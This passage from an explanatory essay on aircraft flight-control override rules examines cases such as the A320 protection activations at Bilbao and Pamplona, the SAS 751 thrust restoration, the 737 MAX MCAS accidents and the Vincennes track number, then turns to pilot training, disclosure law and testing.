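The protection sometimes does what its designers intended. In July 2012, an Air France A321, a longer version of the A320, was approaching Paris when its speed fell without the crew noticing. The protection activated, and the flight ended without injury or damage, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). Incidents like this attract far less attention than accidents, so a list of accidents makes the rule look worse than it is.

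### Gusts and two sidesticks at Bilbao

If a pilot pulls hard enough, a rule that waits for the angle of attack to reach its limit may act too late. Airbus therefore made the A320's software look ahead. In the version known as L80, the protection came on when the *anticipated* angle exceeded α_prot:

anticipated angle = current angle + f × (rate at which the angle is changing)

The factor f was 0 when the sidestick was less than 5° back, rose steadily between 5° and 10°, and was 1 when the stick was more than 10° back. In effect, f was the number of seconds the software looked ahead.

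The two pilots' sidesticks are not connected, and the computer adds their positions together. In an invented example, the angle of attack is 9° and rising by 4° per second, and one pilot is holding the stick 5° back. Then f is 0 and the anticipated angle is 9°, which is below the 12° limit, so the software does not intervene. If the other pilot also pulls back 5°, the total is 10° and f becomes 1. The anticipated angle jumps to 13° and exceeds the limit, although the wing is no closer to a stall than before.

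Something similar happened to an Iberia A320 landing at Bilbao on the night of February 7, 2001. Below 200 feet the aircraft flew through an updraft, a downdraft and another updraft. The pilot flying, a trainee on the type, pushed the stick forward in the first updraft and pulled it back in the downdraft. The captain pulled as well, and their combined stick input soon passed 10°. The second updraft was raising the angle of attack by 3° or 4° per second, and the angle-of-attack protection came on, although the actual angle of attack never exceeded 10°.

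Both pilots were then pulling back to *flare* (raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent), but the software held the nose down. Airspeed then dropped as the wind changed, and CIAIAC thinks the damping term may have treated the drop as part of a phugoid and lowered the nose further. To cancel the protection, the pilots would have had to push the stick forward while descending toward the runway at 1,200 feet per minute. The captain called for go-around thrust below 50 feet, too late for the engines to respond. Alpha floor might have applied it sooner, but the aircraft was already below the height at which that rule stops acting.

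The aircraft hit the runway at 4.75 g. Its nose gear collapsed, and the damage was too costly to repair. One passenger was seriously hurt, and 24 other people had minor injuries, all apparently from the evacuation.

Airbus fed the sidestick movements and the estimated winds into a simulation, and the simulated aircraft behaved as the real one had, so the flight controls had worked as designed. Simulations with older versions of the software, which did not look ahead, could not reproduce the accident. CIAIAC attributed the accident to the protection activating under a combination of gusts, wind changes and inputs from both pilots that was "not considered in the design". It knew of one earlier wrongful activation, on an A320 that landed short of a runway's displaced threshold in Canada in 1999, also at night in gusts.

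Airbus first told crews to use less flap and more speed in gusty conditions, and to go around if a sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet. Less flap helped because it raised α_prot by 2.5°. A new software version, L81, then removed the anticipation term from the A320's trigger. It also let pilots leave the protection below 200 feet without pushing the stick forward, if the stick was less than 8° back and the angle of attack was more than 2° below α_prot. Airlines had to install the software by the end of 2002. Flight International reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection.

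Removing the anticipation term should make the software slower to catch violent maneuvers, because Airbus had added it to catch them earlier. According to CIAIAC, the new software kept the same level of protection against them, but the investigators do not explain how. The change to the exit condition is easier to justify. Close to the ground, a pilot who is pulling back on the stick usually wants to land gently, so the software should respond differently to the same stick position there than at 30,000 feet.

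### Frozen sensors near Pamplona

On November 5, 2014, two sensors stopped moving on an A321 flying near Bilbao with 109 people on board, and the software drew the wrong conclusion from their readings. An interim report by the German accident investigation bureau describes the incident (BFU, 2015).

The A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the passing air. Eight minutes after takeoff from Bilbao, at about 19,500 feet and −35°C, two of them froze in place. From then on, both indicated an angle of attack of about 4.5°, an ordinary value that set off no alarm.

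The danger came from the limit, α_prot, which changes during flight. A wing stalls at a lower angle at high speed, so the software lowers α_prot as the aircraft's *Mach number* (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) increases. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, α_prot fell toward the frozen reading. The captain noticed that the band marking the protection speed on the display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot eased the climb to gain speed, the natural response to a warning about flying too slowly, but a higher speed would lower the limit further.

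At Mach 0.675, α_prot was 4.2°, or 0.3° below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection came on at once and lowered the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick back by up to three quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft leveled off at about 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower, and the captain had to keep pulling to hold it there.

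Full back stick worked because α_max was 5.8°, still above the false, frozen reading of 4.5°, so the software raised the nose to increase the angle. α_max falls as speed increases. If it had fallen below 4.5°, the software would have lowered the nose even with the stick fully back. Airbus later warned airlines that full back stick might not stop the descent in such a case.

The third sensor still worked, but the voting logic was bound to reject it. The computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject one that is too far away. If two sensors are stuck at 4.5° and the third correctly reads x, the average is (9 + x) / 3. The correct reading differs from this average by two thirds of (4.5 − x) and each frozen reading by only one third, so the working sensor reaches any threshold first. The computers rejected it about a minute after the autopilot went off.

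A fault message then pointed to the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew switch off the air data unit connected to it. The crew did so, but it had no effect. The technicians rechecked the three readings and realized that the first two sensors might be frozen. When the crew switched off the second unit, the flight controls changed to a simpler mode without the protection, and the captain could stop pulling. This was 55 minutes after the autopilot went off. The aircraft landed safely.

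Frozen sensors can also keep a protection from acting when it should. In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during checks before its return to the leasing company. The crew deliberately flew slowly at a fairly low altitude, and the aircraft stalled, killing all seven people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without covering its sensors properly. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude, as AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) explains. The French investigators mainly blamed the crew's improvised procedures, but a reading stuck at a low angle does not trigger the protection, however slowly the aircraft flies.

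Repairing every sensor at once with the same new part can give them all the same weakness. The European regulator EASA had ordered airlines to replace the flat plates on certain angle-of-attack sensors with conic ones. An Airbus A330 with the new plates then had all its angle-of-attack sensors blocked during a climb, and the protection activated as its speed increased. EASA suspected the conic plates. An FAA order gave A320-family crews a procedure to follow if this happened to them and offered a return to flat plates as a remedy.

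### The last seconds over the Hudson

On January 15, 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 shortly after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The sensor readings were accurate, and the aircraft was flying slowly at a high angle of attack, but it is debatable whether the protection should have weakened the captain's flare.

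The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214 US Airways Flight 1549, N106US* describes the captain pulling back on the sidestick to land while the protection inhibited the flare. The angle of attack rose from about 8° during the final descent to about 13° at touchdown. The nose probably did not rise further because of the damping term, which lowers the nose when the aircraft slows. An aircraft without engine power slows quickly when its pilot flares, and its airspeed falls in much the same way during this deliberate maneuver as during an unwanted oscillation.

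The commonly repeated figure for the unused margin below α_max, about 3.5°, is plausible but unconfirmed. The captain was using the second of the A320's flap settings. At the third setting, α_max was 17.5°, or 4.5° above the angle at touchdown, so the real margin was probably about that size.

A stronger flare might have softened the impact, which broke open the rear of the fuselage and let water in. But a stall just above the river would have been much worse, and the protection guarded against that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) credited the captain with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail whose electricity kept the stall protection working. According to the board's conclusions, reprinted in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, flaring was difficult because the angle of attack was high, and the angle was high because the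 captain had trouble holding the intended speed under heavy workload and stress.

Another rule may have made it harder for the crew to monitor their speed. The A320's warning system ranks its spoken alerts, and alerts about the ground suppressed those about low speed. The crew already knew they were close to the water, but ground alerts sounded 15 times between 300 feet and the river, and the crew never heard a low-speed alert.

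The NTSB also found that training should teach pilots that the protection may weaken their sidestick inputs. The FAA notes that Airbus did not teach this at the time. The NTSB's full report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), lists the effect of such limits on pilots' inputs among its main safety issues. A pilot who expects a weak flare has a reason to keep more speed in reserve, although training would not have changed the trigger.

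### Different kinds of sensor

The most direct remedy for shared causes is to measure the same fact in different ways. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, so ice in a landing gear strut does not affect it. A rule that required both a compressed strut and a height near zero would probably not have switched the F-35A to ground mode. But if the altimeter failed after a real landing, the same rule could leave the software in flight mode on the runway, with spoilers or reversers locked out as they were at Warsaw.

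Software can also estimate the angle of attack without a vane. With the wings level and the air steady,

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − flight path angle

The pitch angle shows where the nose points relative to the horizon, and the flight path angle shows how steeply the aircraft is climbing or descending. At one moment near Pamplona, the A321's nose was 3.5° below the horizon while it descended at 4,000 feet per minute. At its speed, that put its flight path about 5° below the horizon. The angle of attack, which is the difference between the two angles, was therefore roughly 2°, but the two frozen vanes indicated 4.5°. The aircraft already carried the instruments needed for this comparison.

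As Bilbao illustrates, an updraft raises the real angle of attack before the aircraft's pitch or path has changed much, so a vane detects the gust and the estimate misses it. The estimate can help reveal a frozen vane, but it cannot replace a working one. It also adds software to specify and test, and its own inputs can go wrong.

Using different sensor hardware also costs more, because an airline that buys from two suppliers has to stock, test and maintain both types. It adds less protection than it seems to if both types are exposed to the same hazard, since they can still fail together when the aircraft flies through a freezing cloud or a technician hoses them both down.

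### Checking whether a reading is plausible

Plausibility checks are cheaper because they need only software. The simplest reject a value that is physically impossible or has changed too fast. Neither would have caught the steady 4.5° reading at Pamplona. A better check for that case would flag a reading that stays constant while the aircraft's speed and pitch change.

Such a check is also a rule with a trigger condition, and it can make both kinds of error. If it rejects any vane that has been still for ten seconds, it will reject working sensors in smooth air, and the aircraft may needlessly lose its stall protection. A ten-minute wait would have been too long near Pamplona, where the protection activated about eight minutes after the first vane froze.

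Airbus had trouble finding the right setting. It developed better monitoring for the A330, but FlightGlobal reported that the revised software still missed some blockages and that Airbus had to upgrade it again. For the A320 family, regulators required changes to hardware and software. One FAA order, prompted by the blockage of two sensors on an A321, required airlines to replace certain sensors and test the heating of others, according to the US Department of Transportation. Another order required new software in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, after the department's notices described several cases of blocked sensors.

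Sensor checks also can't catch errors that arise after the sensors take their readings. In 2025 an A320 briefly pitched down by itself with the autopilot on. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that investigators linked the event to intense solar radiation corrupting data, and that Airbus's first assessment pointed to a flight control computer. Such a fault can produce a wrong command even when every vane is accurate. A false spike can also pass a check designed to stop it, as happened in 2008 on Qantas Flight 72, an A330.

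### Limiting the damage from a wrong trigger

If no trigger can be right every time, designers can limit the effect of a false one. They can restrict how far a rule moves a control surface, how long it acts or how often it may act again. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which repeatedly pushed the nose down based on one sensor, lacked adequate limits. In the incident near Pamplona, by contrast, the pilots could still hold the aircraft level, but only by pulling the stick about two thirds of the way back.

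A rule can also act in stages as the evidence grows. At Warsaw, the software could have raised the spoilers partway when the right strut compressed. That would have removed some lift and helped the left wheels settle, which would have provided the evidence needed for full extension. A partial extension after a bounce would do less harm than a full one, although it would still make the aircraft sink.

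Limiting what a rule can do reduces the harm when it triggers by mistake, but also reduces the benefit when it triggers correctly. A stall protection that can lower the nose by only 2° is easy for a pilot to overcome after a false alarm, but it may not save an aircraft that is about to stall. Limits based on height involve the same tradeoff. Alpha floor stops acting below 100 feet on landing, presumably so that the engines don't surge to full thrust as the wheels reach the runway, but an aircraft sinking through 80 feet in a gust may need that thrust.

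### Giving the operator a way out

An off switch lets a person correct the software's inference. The pilots at Warsaw knew, or at least believed, that they were on the runway, but they had no way to override the computer. The switch the Main Commission suggested would have let them deploy the spoilers and reversers anyway. But a crew can also be wrong. The Warsaw pilots thought both sides of the landing gear were down when only the right side had touched firmly. A crew that made the same mistake a few feet above the runway could use the switch and drop the aircraft onto it.

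An off switch is useful only if the operator has time to find it. The crew near Pamplona had about 27,000 feet of height and plenty of fuel, but still needed almost an hour to find it, because no procedure matched their situation and the switch was a button for shutting down an air data unit. Within five weeks, Airbus issued a procedure for turning off two of the three units, and BFU reports that EASA made it mandatory the next day. The procedure removes the stall protection along with the false alarm, so the crew has to watch the angle and speed themselves for the rest of the flight.

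A switch to turn off the protection would have been almost useless at Bilbao, because the pilots had only a few seconds and no reason to suspect the software. When a rule can act so close to the ground, pilots need a way to exit it through the controls they are already using. Airbus provided this by letting pilots leave the protection without pushing the sidestick forward.

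## Telling operators that a rule exists and when it acts

A way to cancel an override helps pilots only if they know, or can quickly work out, that software is overriding them. They can learn this from a manual that describes the rule, from practice with it in training, or from a light or message that appears when it acts. Doing one well does not make up for neglecting the others. In the missile case, the display showed the swap, but nobody had trained the operator to look for it. After the Hudson landing, the NTSB found that training should cover a protection that Airbus had not taught.

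### The throttles on SAS Flight 751

On December 27, 1991, an SAS MD-81 took off from Stockholm with 129 people on board and clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off as the aircraft lifted, and both tail engines sucked it in. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) explains what happened over the next minute and a quarter.

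The ice bent the tips of the fan blades, which disturbed the air flowing into the engines. About 25 seconds after the nose came up, the right engine began to *surge*. In a surge, the compressor can no longer push air into the combustion section, and the flow suddenly reverses with a bang. Pilots normally stop a surge by reducing thrust, but software on this aircraft increased the thrust.

The software was Automatic Thrust Restoration, or ATR. Some airlines reduce thrust shortly after takeoff to spare the people below the noise. If one engine fails at that point, the other is not giving all it could, so ATR raises its thrust. SAS did not use the noise procedure, but McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, fitted ATR as standard. It armed itself when three conditions held:

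- The flight director, which shows pilots what pitch to fly, was set for takeoff.
- The aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground.
- Both engines were below *go-around* thrust, the high setting for breaking off a landing.

Once armed, ATR had to detect an engine failure. It compared the engines' pressure ratios (EPR, the outlet pressure divided by the inlet pressure, which indicates thrust) and the speeds of their fans (N1). One of its trigger conditions was:

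difference in EPR ≥ 0.25 and difference in N1 ≥ 7 percentage points, with the same engine lower on both

At the first surge, the engines' pressure ratios differed by 0.286 (1.943 and 1.657) and their fan speeds by 19.4 percentage points (97.9 and 78.5 percent). Both differences were large enough to meet the rule's thresholds, although the right engine was still running. One second later the autothrottle, which had been holding the throttle levers still, switched to go-around thrust. The levers began to move forward about nine seconds after that.

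The autothrottle always moves both levers together, so ATR also raised the thrust of the engine that had triggered it. The damaged fans produced less pressure than healthy ones at the same throttle setting, so the autothrottle had to push the levers further than usual to reach its target pressure ratio. The extra throttle made the surging worse. The target also rose as the aircraft climbed.

The captain pulled the right lever back a little, but the surging continued. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Training, Deicing and Emergency Checklist Linked in MD-81 Accident* (1993) reports that the lever started forward again as soon as the captain let go. The left engine began to surge 64 seconds after the nose came up. Its throttle was then at 89 percent, compared with 70 percent when the right engine first surged. The pilots never noticed the left engine's surges. The right engine broke up 51 seconds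 after its first surge, and the left engine two seconds later.

The crew glided down through cloud and landed in a field. The fuselage broke into three pieces, but everyone survived, eight with serious injuries. The Swedish board thinks if the right engine's thrust had been low enough and the left engine's thrust had not changed, the engines would probably have kept running and the aircraft could have returned to the airport.

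### A rule described under another heading

Nobody at SAS knew about ATR, although the company had two manuals that described it. The FAA-approved flight manual covered it under "Manual Thrust Cutback Procedures for Noise Abatement", and the manufacturer's operating manual under "Select Flight Director/Autopilot Takeoff Mode". The Swedish board faulted SAS for not reading the manuals carefully enough, because every airline has to know them.

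That is fair, but the manuals made the mistake easy. A training department could understandably skip a noise procedure that its airline doesn't use. Searching for "Automatic Thrust Restoration" would not have helped either, because neither manual used the term until 1992. McDonnell Douglas had even left the system out of its procedures for test-flying new aircraft before delivery.

The cockpit had no dedicated light for ATR, although a related system, which adds fuel when an engine fails on takeoff, lit a lamp marked "ART". When ATR acted, a small mode display changed from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", the light in one button went out and another came on, and the throttle levers moved. Neither pilot on this flight noticed the levers move, though engineers often defend moving levers as a good way to show pilots what an autothrottle is doing. The aircraft was shaking so much that the captain had trouble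 reading the engine instruments.

A clearer manual alone would not have saved the engines. SAS had not trained its pilots to deal with surges, and in a simulator trial after the accident, just reaching the first step of the checklist took about as long as the engines had lasted. A lamp might have drawn the pilots' attention to the throttles, but they would still have needed to know what it meant and what to do. The board considers that pilots who knew about ATR would have had a better chance of noticing the mode change and acting on it. It names ATR and the lack of surge training as contributing causes, but mainly blames the airline's procedures for removing ice.

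The FAA had not foreseen that a surge could trigger ATR. After the accident, it ordered a flight manual change that warned crews of this and listed steps for handling a surge on takeoff, starting with disconnecting the autothrottle.

### What MCAS did

SAS could have found ATR in its manuals, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots could not have learned about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) from theirs. Boeing had mentioned it only in a list of abbreviations.

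The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce extra lift ahead of the wing, which tends to push the nose up. The control column then feels lighter as the pilot pulls toward a stall, but regulations require it to feel heavier. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

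Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-load were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed MCAS at low speed. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-load, so the engineers removed the g-load condition. The stabilizer also has less effect at low speed, so they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

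Both changes made sense for a real approach to a stall. Together, they gave MCAS much more authority and made it easier to trigger, because one false angle-of-attack reading was now enough. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. A pilot could stop it and move the stabilizer back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the angle of attack still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again and could move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees. Because the limit applied to each activation rather than to the total, two activations that nobody countered could move the stabilizer 5 degrees, roughly as far as it would go.

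### Why Boeing left it out of the manual

Boeing's stated reason for not telling pilots about MCAS was that they would hardly ever encounter it, because it acted far outside normal flight. Boeing also reasoned that if MCAS went wrong, the crew would see the stabilizer moving by itself and could follow an existing procedure, turning off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches, without needing to know which software had moved it.

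Boeing also had a commercial reason. It wanted regulators to let pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training were necessary. According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training.

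In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA group that set training requirements agreed, believing that MCAS still acted only at high speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the change to MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

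Even without the deception, the stated reason had a weakness. MCAS should act only "far outside normal flight," but a broken sensor can make it act during an ordinary flight, even just after takeoff.

### The two accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. As soon as the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker.

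No light or message told the pilots that MCAS was acting. The trim wheel beside their knees turned, but it also turns by itself in normal flight. The false reading had also set off the *stick shaker*, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and caused warnings about airspeed and altitude. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ, would have helped. Boeing had intended every MAX to show it, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing learned of the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later software update.

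A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, used the cutout switches and landed safely. But the aircraft's log had no record of the continuous stick shaker or the use of the stabilizer procedure, an omission that Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists among the accident's nine contributing factors. The next crew's manual did not describe the rule either.

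Those factors come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, who also criticized the reliance on a single sensor. The Independent quotes their finding that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made the problem difficult for the crew to diagnose. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, and the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the investigators found the assumptions about the crew's response incorrect, given that MCAS acted repeatedly.

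In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives inquiry concluded that Boeing learned during development that pilots might be slow to diagnose the malfunction, but changed neither the design nor the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

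After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, which referred them to the stabilizer procedure. A few days later, it told them about MCAS by name. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had suddenly begun to indicate about 75 degrees. This crew did use the cutout switches, but the switches also turned off the pilots' own electric trim, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

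In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS, which repeatedly commanded the nose down because of the false reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the report included too little about how the crew had handled the trim and the thrust, which stayed at its takeoff setting. The House inquiry covered both accidents, and the committee's Democratic staff wrote its report. The inquiry found technical miscalculations and poor management judgment at Boeing and lapses in the FAA's oversight, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

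These flights suggest that knowing about a rule is not decisive. The Lion Air crew on the evening before the accident stopped MCAS without having heard of it, and the Ethiopian pilots crashed although their airline had Boeing's bulletin. The first case gives some support to Boeing's view that pilots could manage with the general procedure, but that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian pilots had read about the problem but had never practiced it in a simulator, where they might have learned to bring the nose up with the electric trim before cutting it off, while they could still move the stabilizer. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in 2020, it required both changes to MCAS and simulator training.

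### The disclosure law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its disclosure rules are now in the U.S. Code section *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. Manufacturers of transport category airplanes, which include airliners, must give the FAA "safety critical information". They must explain the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that, "without being commanded by the flight crew", commands a safety-critical function needed to control the airplane in flight or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed.

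The FAA must ensure that the flight manual or the crew's operating manual describes how each such system works and what crews should do if it fails or behaves abnormally. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about such information while acting for a manufacturer.

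MCAS clearly fits the definition, and so does ATR, which moved the throttles without a command. But SAS's manuals already described ATR, and the law does not specify the heading under which a description must appear. The required procedures might not have helped SAS either, because they are for a system that fails or behaves abnormally, and ATR was working as designed. Software that only refuses a command, as the A320's did at Warsaw when it kept the spoilers down though the crew needed them, is not obviously "commanding" anything. The law applies only to one class of civil airplanes, so it does not cover a rule like the one in the missile case.

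The FAA has been slow to write the detailed regulations. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would require manufacturers to mark the safety-critical information in their certification plans and keep it up to date. Manufacturers with approved airplanes would have 90 days to disclose any such information they knew of and had not yet submitted. The FAA expected the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already submit much of this information without labeling it.

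In March 2026, more than five years after the law passed, the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* described the rulemaking as still under way and extended an interim policy that recommends the same labeling but is not binding. The FAA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The law is nevertheless in force, and the FAA has begun to apply other parts of it. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the 737 MAX-7, after requiring changes to its flight control software and crew alerts, partly to comply with the act.

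The proposal and the interim policy concern what manufacturers tell the FAA. Neither would require airlines to train their pilots on a particular override, or require designers to make the system alert pilots when the override acts.

### A reused track number aboard USS Vincennes

An unannounced change in what operators' own inputs mean can also mislead them. On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and several of them believed it was descending toward the ship when it was climbing.

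A ship's combat system gives each aircraft it follows a *track number*. Ships that share data need one number per aircraft, so when two ships have numbered the same aircraft separately, the software drops one number. The Vincennes had given the airliner 4474, and the nearby frigate Sides had given it 4131. The system kept 4131. By later accounts, 4474 was then reassigned to a distant military aircraft that really was descending.

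Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 and typed that number would have seen the other aircraft's altitude. The same keystrokes now had a different result, which was in effect a mode change.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the combat system had worked as designed and that its recorded data showed a steady climb along a commercial air route. It attributed the reports of a descent mainly to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still recommended better displays when he reviewed the inquiry. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and call it out.

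Later analysts have given the reused track number more weight, including Kristen Dotterway in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School and Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma in a 2001 paper on data quality. It would explain why trained operators reported a descent that the recordings contradict. But an operator who misread the shrinking distance to the aircraft as its altitude would have made the same false report, and a frightened operator might have too. The track number plausibly contributed to the captain's decision to fire, but he also fired because the crew had misidentified the airliner's radio signals and got no reply to their warnings.

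The weakness is easy to fix, whatever part it played in 1988. The software could wait several hours before reusing a dropped number, and it could show anyone who typed 4474 the message "4474 is now 4131".

### Experiments on automation surprise

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what they called *automation surprises*, in which cockpit automation does something its pilots did not expect. In an experiment published in 1994, 20 experienced airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 through a scenario designed to test how well they understood its flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. They did well on routine tasks but showed gaps in their knowledge in unusual situations with little time. When they had to break off a takeoff at low speed, for example, most did not realize that unless they disconnected the autothrottle, it would push the thrust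 levers forward again after they pulled them back. The SAS captain had encountered much the same behavior in flight.

In a second experiment, published in 2000, 18 pilots flew a complete simulated flight in an Airbus A320, whose automation can do more without instructions. The automation still surprised them, but the errors were partly of a different kind. Pilots on the older aircraft had often given a command that was wrong for the current mode. On the A320, the automation more often did something unwanted by itself and the pilots stepped in late or not at all.

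Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) then used eye tracking to record where twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the display that shows the automation's mode. They often did not notice when the mode changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

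Each study tested only a small number of pilots. If 10 out of 20 pilots miss a mode change, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The researchers also designed the scenarios to provoke difficulties, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary flights. The studies still show that pilots qualified on these aircraft, in a cockpit that wasn't shaking, can miss changes that the display announces correctly. Replacing "CLMP" with "EPR G/A" in small letters is therefore a poor way to announce anything urgent. A computer can search a design for mode changes that might confuse a pilot, but somebody still has to decide how the cockpit should announce them.

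Louder announcements can cause problems too. On both 737 MAX accident flights, the stick shaker went on falsely for most of the flight and competed for the pilots' attention with everything else they needed to notice. The U.S. Code now requires safety improvements on the 737 MAX, including a way for crews to shut off such false warnings. An announcement works best when it changes something the operator is already looking at. For a missile, the aiming symbol could change shape whenever the next trigger pull would launch a live round.

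### Choosing which rules crews must know

A modern airliner has far more override rules than any pilot could memorize, and a manual that explained them all at length would make the few that matter hard to find. Boeing gave a version of this reason for omitting MCAS from the manual. The concern is serious even though Boeing misused it, and regulators share it. Aviation Week's *FAA Developing Flight Manual Evaluation Process* describes the FAA's plan for checking that manuals contain what regulations require without overloading pilots.

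The objection is a reason to choose rules carefully. One way to compare them is to estimate how many accidents training would prevent:

accidents prevented per flight = chance that the rule causes trouble × (chance that trained crews cope − chance that untrained crews cope)

How often pilots will encounter a rule is not enough to decide whether to teach it, although Boeing's argument for not telling pilots about MCAS was that they would hardly ever see it. Suppose one rule acts on every tenth flight, but crews cope just as well whether or not they have heard of it. Teaching that rule prevents no accidents. Suppose another rule causes trouble on one flight in a million, and half of untrained crews then avoid an accident, compared with nine in ten trained crews. Training prevents 0.4 accidents per million flights, or four a year if the world's airlines make ten million flights a year with that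 type of aircraft.

Designers know the rule too well to judge how well untrained crews will cope with it. A better test is to put ordinary pilots in a simulator, trigger the rule without warning and time their response. A dozen such trials would probably have disproved the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds.

Some features of a rule suggest in advance that it will score badly. Its action may resemble something harmless or another fault, as when MCAS turned a trim wheel that often turns by itself. The operator's natural reaction may also fail or make matters worse. On the A321 near Pamplona, the co-pilot responded to a low-speed warning by speeding up, which brought the false stall protection closer to activating. With MCAS, a pilot who briefly trimmed the nose up only started another five-second countdown.

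How to teach the rule depends on how much time the crew has to respond. If they have seconds, as on the SAS flight, they need to have practiced the response. If they have several minutes, a checklist may be enough, provided they can find the right page before they know what is wrong. This is a reason to arrange the checklist by what pilots will notice, under headings such as "Throttles move forward without a command", rather than by a system's name or purpose. If there is nothing for the crew to do, a paragraph in a reference manual is enough.

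A single trained response can also cover many rules. Pilots can learn to disconnect the autothrottle whenever the throttles do something strange, without knowing which software is responsible. That would have been the right first step for the SAS crew. But switching off an override may also switch off something the crew needs, as the Ethiopian pilots found when they lost their electric trim, so a team should check each general response against every rule it is meant to cover.

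Sometimes the people who prepare a flight need to know about a rule more than the operator at the controls does. By the time the pilot in the missile case pressed the button, it was late to consider the selection logic. Whoever planned a practice shot for a flight carrying live missiles had more time to consider it, as did the ground crew who loaded both kinds. A warning in the planning and loading instructions would have reached them.

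If the list of rules that crews must practice is still too long, the aircraft may have too many rules. The Swedish board thought that airlines that do not use the noise procedure should be able to deactivate ATR. SAS pilots would then not have needed to learn about it.

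## Testing and proving what a rule does

A manual can describe an override rule correctly only if someone has established what the software does. Engineers can do this by running the software and checking the results, or by proving mathematically what it will do. Even a simple rule for choosing a missile has far more cases than a team could test by hand.

### Counting the cases

Imagine an aircraft with eight weapon stations. Each station is empty or holds a practice missile, a live missile or a failed one, and its view is either blocked or clear, so it can be in 4 × 2 = 8 states. The pilot can select any of the eight stations, and the aircraft has four arming modes. The number of cases is

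8⁸ × 8 × 4 = 536,870,912

At one test a minute, trying them all would take about 1,000 years.

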